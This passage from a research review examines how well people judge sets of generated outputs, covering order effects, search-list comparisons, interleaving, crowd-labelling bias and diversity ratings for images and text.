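| 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 7.1 |

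B stays at 5 in any order. The planner therefore prefers B when A's best answers come first and A when they come last, even though A is one point better on average. A planner whose adjustments shrank from 30% to 20%, 10% and 5% would make the opposite mistake, finally judging A at 7.5 in the first order and 4.5 in the second.

Such a fixed adjustment also limits how much a person can learn from a larger set. If the weights add up to 1, the effective sample size is 1 divided by the sum of their squares. For a planner who always moves 40% of the way toward each new answer, it is about 3.8 with five answers and 4.0 with eight, and it never exceeds 4 with any number of answers.

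Measured order effects can be much milder than this. In one experiment in *How does explicit reliability guide choices?*, people combined information from six sources and gave the first on average 27.5% less weight than the last. If the weights rose evenly in between, the effective sample size would be about 5.9 out of 6. The 58–42 split in the experiment with mild and intense faces would reduce the effective sample size by only about 3%. Recency effects of this size do little harm if each rater sees the answers in a different random order, but they do more if every rater sees the same order, because pooling the raters' judgments then does not remove the bias.

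### What produces primacy and what produces recency

Hogarth and Einhorn predicted that the effect depends on when people give their verdict, how complex the items are, and how many there are. People who give a verdict after every item should show recency, because they attend to the newest item each time they update. People who give one verdict at the end of a short, simple series should show primacy, because they form a first impression and adjust it once for everything that follows. If the items are complex, people should update one item at a time even when they give only one verdict at the end, which favours recency. In a long series, people should tire and later items should change their opinion less, which favours primacy.

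The model predicts recency for sets of eight chatbot answers, because the answers are complex and the sets are short. There is good evidence for recency when people update as they go. In *People display consistent recency and primacy effects in behavior and neural activity*, people continuously revised an estimate of an average and showed substantial recency but only a little primacy. This may happen because people give too little weight to their existing beliefs, which *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* shows would produce recency.

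The evidence on single verdicts is more mixed. The students who averaged numbers for Brezis and colleagues answered only at the end, and under the model a short series of simple items should have produced primacy. They showed recency instead, most strongly with four numbers. On the four-number sequences, students who showed more recency were also less accurate (recency and error correlated at 0.61). Brezis and colleagues suggest that these students remembered only the last few numbers on some trials. The results from the long series of 17 claims fit the model better, because the first claim influenced people's summaries.

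Mason and colleagues describe work by Montgomery and Unnava, who found that people gave extra weight to the latest items when they judged a sequence immediately, but to the earliest items when they judged it after a pause. People's recall shifted in the same way, which suggests that they were judging from memory.

In a set comparison, this could bias judgments of the two sets differently. If the planner reads all of A's answers and then all of B's, several minutes will have passed since reading A's when the planner gives a verdict. The planner might then be comparing A's first answers with B's last ones. These experiments didn't test that. A developer could check by having some raters read A first and others B first, and by shuffling the answers within each set.

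However, shuffling can't make an individual rater consistent. The people who continuously revised their estimates did so in both a perceptual task and a value task, and those who showed more recency in one also showed more in the other. A developer could find out how much a rater's verdicts depend on order by showing that person the same two sets twice, weeks apart and in opposite orders.

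## What search evaluation and crowd labelling show

A search engine answers a query with a list, so comparing two search engines is close to a set comparison. The items are real text, and the judges can take as long as they like. People easily notice large differences between lists, but their preferences between similar lists match expert ratings of the individual results only about two-thirds of the time. Crowd labelling of text has a related problem, because the label a worker gives one item can depend on the items shown with it.

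### Two lists side by side

In *Evaluation by comparing result sets in context* (2006), Thomas and Hawking describe a search page that shows results from different search engines side by side. People use it for their own searches and say which list they prefer, so they know what they were looking for, while a hired rater has to guess. Sanderson, Paramita and colleagues, in *Do User Preferences and Evaluation Measures Line Up?* (2010), describe a test of the method in which people clearly preferred Google's results 1 to 10 over its results 21 to 30. In *Experiences evaluating personal metasearch* (2008), Thomas and Hawking report that volunteers also accepted the method in a tool that searched all their usual online sources.

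Passing that test is a minimum requirement, since developers usually need to compare two versions of a system that are almost equally good. To make the task harder, Sanderson and colleagues chose 79 pairs of lists with equal numbers of relevant results in the top ten. The lists came from 19 search systems and were produced for TREC, a research competition in which assessors mark each result as relevant or not. Crowd workers were told what the searcher was looking for and saw ten results from each system, with titles, web addresses and usually short extracts. They could choose either list, call the two equally good, or say that neither was relevant.

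One in five comparisons was a trap question, in which one of the lists answered an entirely different query. The researchers discarded all answers from the 46 of 342 workers who failed a trap, leaving 296. Traps like this catch workers who click at random, but they don't detect subsampling, because a worker can pass by reading one result from each list. A developer could detect subsampling by using two sets that differ in only two or three outputs.

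The median time for five comparisons was just over six minutes. That is about 75 seconds per comparison of 20 results, or less than four seconds per result. Most workers also wrote a reason for their choice in that time. At 240 words a minute, the city planner would need more than 13 minutes just to read two sets of eight 200-word answers.

Sanderson and colleagues then checked whether the list workers preferred also scored higher on standard measures of search quality, which are calculated from the assessors' marks. Precision is the share of the ten results that are relevant. Reciprocal rank depends only on how high the first relevant result appears. nDCG counts all the relevant results but gives less weight to those further down, and expected reciprocal rank assumes people read down the list until something satisfies them. The table leaves out pairs that tied on the measure and gives the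 corrected figures, which replaced faulty ones in the conference proceedings.

| Measure | Pairs | Workers agreed | Workers rated lists equal | Workers disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nDCG, all pairs | 247 | 65% | 9% | 27% |
| nDCG, smaller differences | 155 | 62% | 10% | 28% |
| nDCG, larger differences | 92 | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| Reciprocal rank | 237 | 67% | 9% | 24% |
| Precision | 210 | 62% | 9% | 29% |
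| Expected reciprocal rank | 247 | 66% | 9% | 25% |

None of the differences between measures, or between small and large gaps, was statistically significant. These figures combine the votes of about eight workers per pair, so they don't show how accurate a single worker is. A measure can also leave out something that people reasonably care about, so not every disagreement is a worker's mistake.

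Precision is the most informative measure for set comparisons. When each result is either relevant or not, precision is the average quality of the list. When both lists contained at least one relevant result, workers preferred the list with more relevant results 49% of the time and the other list 42% of the time. They did much better when only one list contained relevant results, choosing that list 72% of the time and the one without 20% of the time. The average gap in nDCG was about the same in both cases, so a larger gap can't explain the improvement. Workers seem to have noticed when a list had no relevant results, but hardly responded to how many relevant results a list had.

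The workers' written reasons also support this. Of the 1,307 comments Sanderson and colleagues sorted, 265 mentioned a specific link, such as the Wikipedia page for a town, while only 123 mentioned the number of useful results. One worker rejected a list because of a single pornographic result.

Comparing lists side by side reveals differences that ordinary use can hide. Sanderson and colleagues describe an experiment by Smith and Kantor in which some people unknowingly used a search engine whose lists started at the 300th-ranked result. These people found relevant pages about as successfully as everyone else, apparently because they made more searches. People who try one chatbot at a time may also reword their prompts until a weak chatbot gives them what they need, without ever realising how weak it is.

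### Why a ranked list is not a random sample

The order of a chatbot's eight answers to the planner is arbitrary, but a search engine puts its best guesses first. People therefore have good reason to concentrate on the top of a list. nDCG reflects this by giving the result in position i a weight of

1 / log₂(i + 1),

so the second result counts 63% as much as the first, and the tenth 29% as much. A rater who applied these weights to ten randomly ordered chatbot answers would have an effective sample size of 8.3. With weights of 1/i, which fall faster, it would be 5.5, below the 64% needed to match separate pair votes.

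In *Predicting user preferences*, Sirotkin (2011) found signs that people pay little attention to the lower results in a search list. Thirty-one students compared a search engine's results in their original order with its top 50 results shuffled at random. They judged the random list better in about 26% of cases. The students also rated results individually, so Sirotkin could test whether the average rating of a list's first few results predicted which list people preferred.

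The prediction was best when it used the first six results. The share of preferences it got right was 80 percentage points higher than the share it got wrong, so it got between 80% and 90% right, depending on how many it left undecided. Adding the seventh to tenth results made it worse, probably because the students had hardly looked at them. This is encouraging for set comparisons because people's verdicts on whole lists largely matched the average of single ratings. But the two lists often differed greatly in quality, and Sirotkin notes that the figures may be too high because he chose the settings that gave the best predictions.

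Users also see a whole list of search results but usually only one chatbot answer. A searcher can pick the best of ten results and ignore the rest, so one excellent link may justify preferring a list. A chatbot's answer is sampled at random from its policy, and if that answer is terrible, the good ones it might have given don't help the user. Raters used to judging search results might therefore give a chatbot too much credit for its best answer.

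### Queries with several meanings

A person who types an ambiguous query such as "jaguar" may want the animal or the car. If the intended meaning is unclear, a search engine should return some results about each. How well the results cover the different meanings is a property of the set, because it can't be judged from any single result.

Sanderson and colleagues originally wanted workers to judge coverage directly. In a pilot, they showed workers an ambiguous query with two lists and asked which list was better, expecting them to consider all the query's meanings. The workers couldn't do this reliably, though Sanderson and colleagues give no figures for the pilot. The workers saw only the query, so some of them may not have known all its meanings and couldn't have noticed if one was missing. The failure may therefore reflect missing knowledge as much as an inability to judge coverage.

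In the main experiment, the researchers told each worker to imagine wanting one particular meaning and to choose the better list for that purpose. Different workers judged different meanings. The researchers then averaged each list's share of the votes across the meanings, giving every meaning equal weight. If list A gets 90% of the votes for the animal and 20% for the car, its average is 55%, so it wins overall even though 80% of the workers judging for the car chose list B.

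The combined verdicts matched measures of diversity about as well as the separate verdicts had matched ordinary measures of quality.

| Measure of diversity | Pairs | Workers agreed | Workers disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| α-nDCG, all pairs | 78 | 64% | 31% |
| α-nDCG, smaller differences | 42 | 60% | 36% |
| α-nDCG, larger differences | 36 | 69% | 25% |
| Cluster recall | 78 | 69% | 26% |
| Novelty- and rank-biased precision | 79 | 65% | 30% |
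| Intent-aware precision | 47 | 60% | 38% |

α-nDCG is a version of nDCG that gives less credit for a result if earlier ones already cover the same meaning. Cluster recall is the percentage of meanings that the list covers at all, and this simple figure predicted preferences as well as the more elaborate ones.

This method produces a verdict on coverage without asking raters to judge it directly. A developer could do the same for the planner's prompt by asking one rater which set is better for cyclists, another which is better for bus passengers, and so on. Someone must list the relevant groups or meanings before the comparison starts, and the verdict depends on that list. Golbus, Zitouni and colleagues (2014), in *Contextual and Dimensional Relevance Judgments for Reusable SERP-Level Evaluation*, object that the meanings used in search research are often artificial.

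### Labelling each result in light of another

When a search engine changes, its lists change too, so old verdicts on whole lists don't apply to the new lists. Labels on single pages remain useful because a program can recombine them to score any list that contains those pages. But, like any scores for single items, these labels don't show whether pages in a list repeat each other.

In *Evaluating Search Systems Using Result Page Context* (2010), Bailey, Craswell and colleagues had judges assess each part of a results page while they could see the whole page. Golbus and colleagues asked trained judges to grade a page both by itself and as if the user had just read one other page. The five grades ran from "bad" to "perfect", and the pages came from 457 real queries.

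About 75% of the grades were the same in both conditions, 22% moved by one step, and 3% moved further. Some of the changes made sense. For a query combining the names of Rick James and Dave Chappelle, photographs of Chappelle dressed as James could look irrelevant until the judge had watched the comedy sketch they came from. Other changes may be random, but Golbus and colleagues didn't measure how often judges change a grade when they see the same page alone twice. Different judges agreed only moderately in both conditions, with a kappa of 0.41 for pages alone and 0.37 for pages in context (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

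Context helped most with novelty. Judges could mark a question as not applicable, and they graded novelty for only 23% of pages seen alone, compared with 82% of pages seen after another page. Asking how much a page adds makes little sense without an earlier page for comparison, but one earlier page was usually enough for judges to answer, which supports using pairs to measure variety.

Golbus and colleagues also tested whether grades given in context better predicted which of two lists people preferred side by side. Using these grades improved some measures and worsened others. A program predicted most of the grades, because collecting one for every pair of pages would have been too expensive. It was right about 75% of the time, about as often as if it had assumed that context never changes a grade. When the researchers used only grades from real judges, which were all relative to the top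 result, giving those grades more weight reduced agreement with people's preferences. Labels in context therefore help judges answer questions about novelty, but this experiment is weak evidence that such labels can replace a verdict on the whole list.

In the side-by-side comparisons, judges had at least a slight preference for one list on 91% of queries but a strong preference on only 23%. A form that forces raters to choose between two sets would count slight and strong preferences equally.

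### Mixing two systems' results and counting clicks

Interleaving uses clicks to compare two search engines, without asking users to judge them. Radlinski and Craswell (2010), in *Comparing the Sensitivity of Information Retrieval Metrics*, describe a version modelled on two captains picking sports teams. In each round, a coin toss decides which engine picks first, and each engine in turn adds to a shared list its highest-ranked result that isn't already there. The user sees an ordinary page of results and doesn't know that it has two sources. The engine whose picks get more clicks wins that search.

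Radlinski and Craswell used this method on five pairs of versions of a commercial search engine, with about 220,000 searches for most pairs. Even in the pair with the largest difference, the better version won only about 51.4% of the time. The next table shows how often a random sample of searches gave the same winner as the full data, averaged over the five pairs.

| Searches with clicks | Same winner as the full data |
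|---|---|
| 1,000 | 70% |
| 5,000 | 86% |
| 10,000 | 91% |
| 50,000 | 99% |

They estimate that clicks from 50,000 searches are about as reliable as expert grades for 5,000 queries, or for more than 10,000 queries when the two versions are especially close. At up to 20 results per query, 5,000 queries could require 100,000 grades. Clicks cost almost nothing once a search engine has users. Giving more weight to clicks further down the page made small samples more consistent, perhaps because many people click the top result out of habit.

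One of the five pairs was a real example of the lopsided quality that makes single comparisons misleading. Measured by average precision, the new version was much better for some rare queries and slightly worse for many common ones. The old version usually scored higher in small samples of judged queries, which often included no rare ones, while the new version usually scored higher in large samples. The same thing happens with the policy that is brilliant one time in ten. Here, though, the remedy was to test more queries, which didn't require any judge to assess a larger set.

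A developer could adapt interleaving to chatbots by shuffling A's and B's answers together, hiding their sources, asking the planner to tick the useful ones and counting the ticks for each chatbot. The planner wouldn't have to remember which answers came from which chatbot or form an overall impression of either. But this is sample-level feedback, and the planner can't judge properties of each set, such as variety, once the sets are mixed. Interleaving search results loses this information too, because Radlinski and Craswell's program skips near-duplicates when it builds the shared list.

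### How neighbouring items change a label

A rater who ticks or scores answers one by one may still be influenced by the other answers on the page. In *Leveraging In-Batch Annotation Bias for Crowdsourced Active Learning*, Zhuang and Young (2015) showed crowd workers LinkedIn comments in groups of five and asked them to pick out the inappropriate ones. Workers called a comment with a link to a YouTube video inappropriate when the other four comments had no links, but acceptable when the other four all linked to the same video.

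Zhuang and Young then placed the same comments in different batches and compared the workers' labels with those of trained employees. Workers were less likely to recognise an inappropriate comment when its batch contained at least one other. They were also more likely to condemn an acceptable comment when its batch contained two or three inappropriate ones. But they wrongly condemned fewer comments when they saw them in batches than when they saw them alone.

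Workers probably missed the comments because they expect few bad ones and hesitate to mark several in the same batch. *Debiasing Crowdsourced Batches* (Zhuang, Parameswaran and colleagues, 2015) models this behaviour. With probability λ, a worker judges each comment in a batch on its merits. Otherwise the worker ranks the comments from worst to best, decides how many to mark regardless of how bad they are, and marks that many, starting with the worst. Fitting the model to the LinkedIn labels gave an estimate of 0.79 for λ. In the other 21% of cases, the modelled probability of marking no comments was more than 60%, and the probability of marking one was about 25%.

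Labelling each policy's outputs in separate batches can therefore understate the difference between policies. Suppose 10% of chatbot A's outputs are bad and 40% of chatbot B's are. Under the model, the 21% of batches that workers judge by ranking will show the same average number of bad outputs for both chatbots, so the measured gap will be 0.79 × 30, or about 24 percentage points instead of 30. Putting outputs from both chatbots in every batch would avoid most of this loss, because a worker who marks only the worst one or two will mostly mark B's.

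Zhuang and colleagues also used the model to correct the labels. They estimated its parameters from test questions with known answers, then worked out which labels would best explain what the workers had marked. Majority vote found 80% of the inappropriate comments and the corrected labels found 88%, while the share of flagged comments that were inappropriate barely changed. The correction raised F1, which combines these two measures, from 86.1 to 90.4. An easier fix, replacing the majority rule with the vote cut-off that worked best on the test questions, achieved more than half of that gain, raising F1 to 88.5.

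Collecting more labels doesn't solve the problem. In simulated data, the F1 score of majority votes fell as the number of labels grew, because the workers all had the same bias.

### How earlier items change a label

The order of items matters even when workers see them one at a time. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for this in existing datasets with the formula

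label = β₀ + β₁ × previous label + β₂ × correct label + random error.

If workers judged each item independently of the previous one, β₁ would be zero. In one dataset, workers scored 100 machine translations in a row on a slider from 0 to 100. The value of β₁ was 0.03 for the better workers, which is small but statistically significant, and 0.19 for those rejected by quality checks. Translations scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a high-scoring translation than after a low-scoring one.

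Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced this gap only to 0.12, because they all saw the translations in the same order. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a different random order. For the better workers, the effect was about three times as strong in the first third of the translations as in the last third, so a few practice items before the real ones might help.

The quality checks in this dataset were more demanding than an off-topic trap. The 100 translations included ten deliberately damaged copies of others, ten exact repeats and ten translations by human experts. To pass, a worker had to score the damaged copies below the originals, by a margin larger than the variation in their scores for the repeats. A similar check for set comparisons would show raters a set and a copy of it with a few answers made worse.

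In other tasks, the previous item had the opposite effect. When workers judged which of two events in a text happened first, giving an answer lowered the odds of giving it again next time by about 43%, even among the more accurate workers. They may have expected the answers to alternate, as gamblers expect red after a run of black. Another possible reason is contrast, where a good item makes the next one look worse.

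In *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration* (2013), Scholer, Kelly and colleagues found a contrast effect among people judging documents for a search engine. People who saw poor documents early on gave later ones higher scores, as if their standard for relevance had dropped. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) reports the same effect in language models that judge documents in batches, so replacing human raters with AI ones may not remove it.

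Contrast and its opposite would distort a set comparison in different ways. Suppose the two chatbots are equal in quality and the planner reads all of A's answers before B's. Under contrast, strong answers from A would raise the planner's standard and make B seem worse, while poor answers would lower it and make B seem better. With the opposite effect, which Mathur and colleagues found for translations, B's scores would move towards A's, so a real difference between the chatbots would look smaller. Having half the raters read B first would cancel the unfair advantage from contrast but wouldn't restore a difference that had shrunk in both orders.

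## Whether people can judge the variety of generated outputs

People can usually tell which of two small sets of pictures is more varied if they know which feature to look at. They do worse with larger sets, though counting helps. With written answers, they can separate very varied sets from sets of paraphrases, but they agree less about ordinary sets and may underrate the variety of badly written ones.

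### Image sets with a known answer

The crowd workers who couldn't judge how well search results covered an ambiguous query may not have known what to look for. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of telling people what to look for in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*. They chose ten pairs of a concept and an attribute, such as flowers and colour, animals and background, or chairs and material. For each pair, they used the image generator Imagen 3 to make three sets of eight pictures. For flowers and colour, one set showed roses in eight colours, another showed eight kinds of red flower, and the third showed eight kinds of flower, each in a different colour.

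A question about colour has a known answer because the roses and the mixed set are equally varied in colour, and both vary more than the red flowers. Raters saw two sets side by side and could answer that the left was more diverse, the right was more diverse, both were equally diverse, or they were unable to answer.

When the form didn't name the attribute, raters matched the known answer 30.0% of the time for sets of four and 26.7% for sets of eight, which Albuquerque and colleagues describe as chance level. The question "which set is more diverse?" is ambiguous, so these scores don't show that people are bad at seeing variety. A rater who noticed every difference and judged variety overall would call the roses and the red flowers equally diverse, and would place the mixed set above both. Only the judgement that the mixed set is more diverse than the red flowers matches the known answer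 about colour. If all three comparisons were equally common, this rater would score 33%, about the same as the real raters.

Naming the attribute raised accuracy to 82.5% for sets of four, but only to 53.3% for sets of eight. Albuquerque and colleagues then asked raters to count the different colours, materials or backgrounds in each set before giving a verdict, which raised accuracy for sets of eight to 77.9%.

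Counting gives raters two numbers to compare instead of a vague impression. It keeps their attention on the attribute, since a rater counting colours has no reason to think about kinds of flower. It probably also discourages subsampling, since counting properly requires looking at every picture. Raters also no longer need to remember an impression of one set while studying the other. Their verdicts correlated strongly with their counts (0.88), so a developer could collect only the counts and let a program compare them.

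With only ten pairs, one pair that every rater gets wrong lowers accuracy by ten percentage points. Some of the mistakes may also have come from the image generator rather than the raters. In a set of chairs meant to show eight materials, every rater counted only three or four kinds, and Albuquerque and colleagues inspected the chairs and agreed that they looked similar. The test was otherwise easy, because each set was meant to contain either eight different values of the attribute or just one, and two real image generators will rarely differ that much.

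Counting different kinds also doesn't measure balance. A set with seven pictures of men and one of a woman contains two genders, as does a set with four of each. To compare the gender balance of image generators' outputs for the prompt "a software engineer", raters would have to count how many pictures show women.

### Comparing five image generators

Albuquerque and colleagues used the counting form to compare five image generators on 86 pairs of concepts and attributes. Each generator made 20 pictures per prompt, which the researchers randomly combined into ten sets of eight. Five raters judged each comparison. Including the pilot tests, 20 annotators provided 24,591 annotations. With the final form, they took an average of 32 seconds to make two counts and give a verdict, or two seconds per picture.

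The raters agreed with each other very well. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement on the same scale as kappa, was above 0.8 for every pair of generators, while the search judges who graded web pages had a kappa of only about 0.4. But raters can agree with each other and still be wrong, as those who undercounted the chairs did, and in the main study nobody knew the right answers.

Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 did best, since no other generator significantly beat either one. The older Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2 didn't significantly beat any generator. This order is plausible, which is mildly reassuring. However, ten sets of eight drawn from 20 pictures overlap heavily, with each picture appearing in four sets on average, so ten verdicts on the same prompt are less informative about a generator than ten verdicts on fresh pictures would be. The study also deliberately used prompts without people,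 so it didn't test the kind of variety that matters most for social bias.

A program may be able to do the counting. Albuquerque and colleagues tried the Vendi Score, which uses the similarity between pictures to estimate how many effectively different ones a set contains. It matched the raters' judgments about 65% of the time, and about 80% of the time when the raters' counts for the two sets differed by more than four. They also prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose AI model, to count and then compare, and it was more accurate than the human raters on the ten test pairs. Newer models are probably even more accurate. People may be more useful for deciding which attributes matter than for counting them.

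### When users choose what should vary

T-DIG (Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues, 2026) is a system that rewrites a prompt in several ways so that the resulting pictures differ in whatever respect the user requests. The researchers collected 405 requests from 58 people. Some asked for variation in a single feature, such as art style. Others asked for variation in several at once, such as the size and colour of a squirrel, the colour of a helicopter and the terrain below.

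A separate group of raters then saw two sets of four pictures side by side, one from T-DIG and one from another method. The form named the requested feature. Raters gave each set two scores from 1 to 10, one for how much that feature varied and one for how well the set matched the original prompt. Three people rated each pair of sets, giving about 2,400 ratings in total.

A majority of raters judged T-DIG's set more varied on 64–96% of screens, depending on the image generator and the rival method. T-DIG averaged between 7.4 and 8.3 for variety, compared with 2.4 to 3.9 for pictures drawn repeatedly from the original prompt. Such a wide gap is easy to see, and it's unsurprising because ordinary sampling doesn't use the user's request. The closest rival was the same system before training, which did receive the request and scored between 5.6 and 6.9.

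These results show that people can apply a named feature even when it comes from another user's free-form request. They don't show how often raters would be correct when two sets are close, because there is no known right answer to check them against. Some users also noticed a lack of variety without counting. One had asked for women of different races and pointed out that two of them were Asian. Another complained that the yukatas (light cotton kimonos) differed in colour but hardly in style.

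### Variety in written responses

Tevet and Berant (2020) ran an early test on text in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*. They asked crowd workers to write five responses that were as different as possible in content. The same workers then chose one of their responses and reworded it five times. Both sets were supposed to vary in wording, but only the first varied in meaning. For example, when someone asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes, the first set of replies might range from "Nothing, really" to "Pretty much everything", while all five replies in the second mean "not much".

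Tevet and Berant collected 100 varied sets and 100 reworded sets for each of three tasks, which were ending a short story, replying to a Reddit comment, and completing a sentence from its first three words. Ten other workers rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged these ratings and looked for the cut-off that best separated the two kinds of sets.

| Task | People | Best automatic measure |
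|---|---|---|
| Story endings | 95% | 90% |
| Replies to comments | 81% | 79% |
| Sentence completions | 89% | 82% |

The percentages show how many sets fell on the correct side of the cut-off. They somewhat overstate how well people judge variety, because the researchers chose the cut-off after seeing the ratings and because each figure combines ten raters. Tevet and Berant needed about ten ratings per set for stable results, so one rater would probably do worse. The sets were also extreme cases. A developer comparing two chatbots will seldom find that one gives five different ideas while the other repeats one idea five times.

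Asking workers specifically about content barely changed the results, with accuracies of 94%, 83% and 88%. Naming the attribute made a far bigger difference with pictures, probably because two kinds of variety conflicted in the picture sets and raters couldn't guess which one counted. Readers of text seem to assume that "diverse" means diverse in meaning.

In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025), eleven people judged whether the two responses in each of 105 pairs differed in a way that would matter to a user. Another eleven judged the same pairs using a definition of difference suited to the task, such as different creative elements for a riddle or different views for advice. The two groups' majority votes had a correlation of 0.90. People in the same group agreed with each other about 99% of the time on questions with definite answers,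 but only 74% of the time on creative writing.

Raters comparing the variety of the planner's urban transport proposals probably need to be told which feature to judge, because the proposals can vary in several ways that matter. In the earlier example with two sets of five proposals, a rater who counts means of travel will choose the first set, while one who counts policy tools, such as tolls and parking meters, might choose the second. The person who writes the question therefore partly determines which set raters choose.

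People agree less when the difference in variety is smaller. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, asked five people with linguistic training to choose the more diverse of two sets of four sentences. Each sentence had to include the same few words, such as "dog", "park" and "couple", and the researchers made some sets less varied by swapping in paraphrases. The annotators agreed only moderately over 70 comparisons (kappa = 0.45). Their choices matched GPT-4o's about 81% of the time.

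GPT-4o could judge which set was more varied only when it scored each set separately. When the researchers asked it to choose directly, it picked the second set in 87% of cases. They let people choose directly because they assumed that order doesn't affect human judgements, although it often does.

*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) reports a smaller study in which participants compared a model trained for variety with an ordinary one on 18 prompts, and rated from 0 to 1 which was more diverse. Scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.88 in favour of the trained model, with an average of 0.66. None favoured the ordinary model, but on several prompts participants saw little or no difference.

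### Rating a whole set or judging its pairs

Raters may not need to see a whole set if a program can combine many small judgements about pairs. Tevet and Berant compared the two methods on a language model's replies to Reddit comments. The model wrote the replies at different temperatures. A higher temperature makes its choice of words more random, so if people can judge variety, their ratings should rise with the temperature.

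Ratings of whole sets had a correlation of 0.81 with temperature. When workers instead rated the similarity of every pair in a set, their average rating had a correlation of 0.74, and the method cost $1,120 rather than $360. Tevet and Berant concluded that rating the whole set is better.

But the whole sets contained ten replies, while the pairs came from sets of five. Five replies reveal less about the temperature than ten do, so the pair method might have scored lower even if people judged pairs well. The researchers used smaller sets for the pairs to keep the cost down, since five replies make ten pairs and ten replies make 45. The experiment therefore suggests that rating whole sets is cheaper, but it doesn't settle whether it is more accurate.

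Temperature is also an imperfect stand-in for variety of meaning. Scores from a program that counted distinct words and phrases had a correlation of 0.89 with temperature, higher than that of people's ratings. Tevet and Berant take this as a sign that temperature mostly changes wording. At high temperatures, some of the text turned into nonsense, which this kind of program scores as highly varied.

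They also tested whether people do better when they compare two sets than when they rate one. Workers saw two sets of five responses and chose the more diverse one. They picked the set generated at the higher temperature 88–90% of the time, and their judgements correlated more strongly with the difference in temperature than judgements did with temperature in the single-set test.

| Task | Rating one set | Comparing two sets |
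|---|---|---|
| Story endings | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Replies to comments | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Sentence completions | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Most of the automatic measures also improved, so the comparison task may have been easier. Tevet and Berant drew no conclusion. There is a slight hint that comparing helps people in particular. On replies to comments, the human raters' correlation rose by 0.08, while none of the five automatic measures rose by more than 0.04. But this is weak evidence, because one correlation is with a temperature and the other is with a difference between two temperatures.

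### How large the sets should be

In a pilot with graduate students, Tevet and Berant found that people have difficulty judging the diversity of more than ten responses. They give no figures, and this seems to be the only reported limit for text. The responses were mostly single sentences, so ten of them might total a hundred words, half the length of one of the planner's 200-word answers. The limit for long answers is therefore probably lower.

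Small sets are easier to judge, but they reveal less about the policy behind them. Suppose one image generator draws flowers in eight colours equally often and another uses only four of those colours. A rater who counts colours perfectly could still miss this difference when comparing one small set from each.

| Set size | Eight-colour generator shows more colours | Tie | Four-colour generator shows more colours |
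|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54% | 35% | 11% |
| 8 | 87% | 11% | 1% |

The accuracies that Albuquerque and colleagues measured give a rough idea of how much raters' mistakes matter. With sets of four, a rater would correctly choose the more varied generator about 45% of the time (54% × 82.5%). With sets of eight, this would be 47% without a counting step and 68% with one, so doubling the number of pictures would barely help raters who don't count. These estimates ignore mistakes that happen to lead to the right choice and assume that raters would be as accurate here as they were on the more extreme test sets, but they suggest that larger sets are worthwhile only if raters count.

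### How quality affects judgements of variety

Tevet and Berant's pilot also showed that people give low diversity ratings to sets that are varied but badly written. In the main experiments, they therefore asked workers to rate the quality of one response first and then to ignore quality when judging diversity. They didn't measure how well this worked.

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) suggests that the effect can be large. The study compared three models, each trained with a different method to write varied stories. For 30 prompts, three people scored sets of five stories from 1 to 5 for quality and diversity. The automatic measure in the table runs from 0 to 1 and is based on genre, tone, style and names.

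| Model | Quality (people) | Diversity (people) | Diversity (automatic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQO | 4.0 | 2.8 | 0.38 |
| DDPO | 1.8 | 3.0 | 0.64 |
| DivLM | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.71 |

DDPO is about 80% of the way from DQO to DivLM on the automatic measure, but only about 12% of the way on the human scores. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest that people were reluctant to call a set diverse when its stories were poor, and almost none of DDPO's stories were complete. Alternatively, DDPO's automatic score may be too high, because a program may assign different genres to fragments that readers find equally pointless. People still rated DDPO slightly more diverse than DQO, so quality didn't completely override variety in their judgments.

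This matters if a developer wants to judge variety and quality separately. A chatbot with a wide range of clumsy ideas could lose on both, even though the ideas might only need editing. Scoring the two separately, as Khanuja and colleagues did with pictures, lets raters express a difference. But Solati Dehkordi and Lampos also used separate scores and still found signs of the effect.

Judging variety also takes different skills from judging average quality. A rater can count the colours in a set of pictures without deciding how good any picture is, and a second red rose doesn't change the count. To judge average quality, the rater has to evaluate every output, and a second bad answer lowers the average as much as the first. A rater who is good at one may therefore not be good at the other, as with the drawings of strawberries.

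In *CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026), three students with technical backgrounds compared sets of five short stories, one set from a model trained to be more creative and one from an ordinary model, and judged which set was more diverse, which was better and which was more creative. On the 14 prompts that all three judged, their agreement (kappa) was 0.72 for creativity, 0.42 for diversity and −0.17 for quality, which is worse than chance. The researchers dropped the quality judgments. Over all 50 prompts, the creativity-trained model won 70% of the comparisons on creativity and 57% on diversity, but only the creativity result was statistically significant.

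Fourteen prompts are too few to show that people can't compare the quality of two sets. The two models may also have been hard to rank, since the trained model had higher automatic scores for fluency and the ordinary one had higher scores for coherence and relevance. Students who valued different qualities could then have disagreed without misjudging any story. The students didn't score the stories one by one, so the study doesn't show whether they were bad at averaging quality across a set.

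## Whether people can judge a whole policy from a few cases

A developer who shows a rater eight answers wants to know how good the policy that produced them is overall, including on answers the rater will never see. People seem to apply much the same standard to one case as to many, at least in medicine. But a few clips of an agent's behaviour can lead them to choose the worse agent, and a language model's success on one question can make them trust it too much on another.

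### One patient or a thousand

In 1963, the economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who would refuse a bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but would accept 100 such bets. A hundred bets gain $5,000 on average, and the chance of an overall loss is less than one in 2,000. Most later experiments found that other people also like such bets better when they can play many times.

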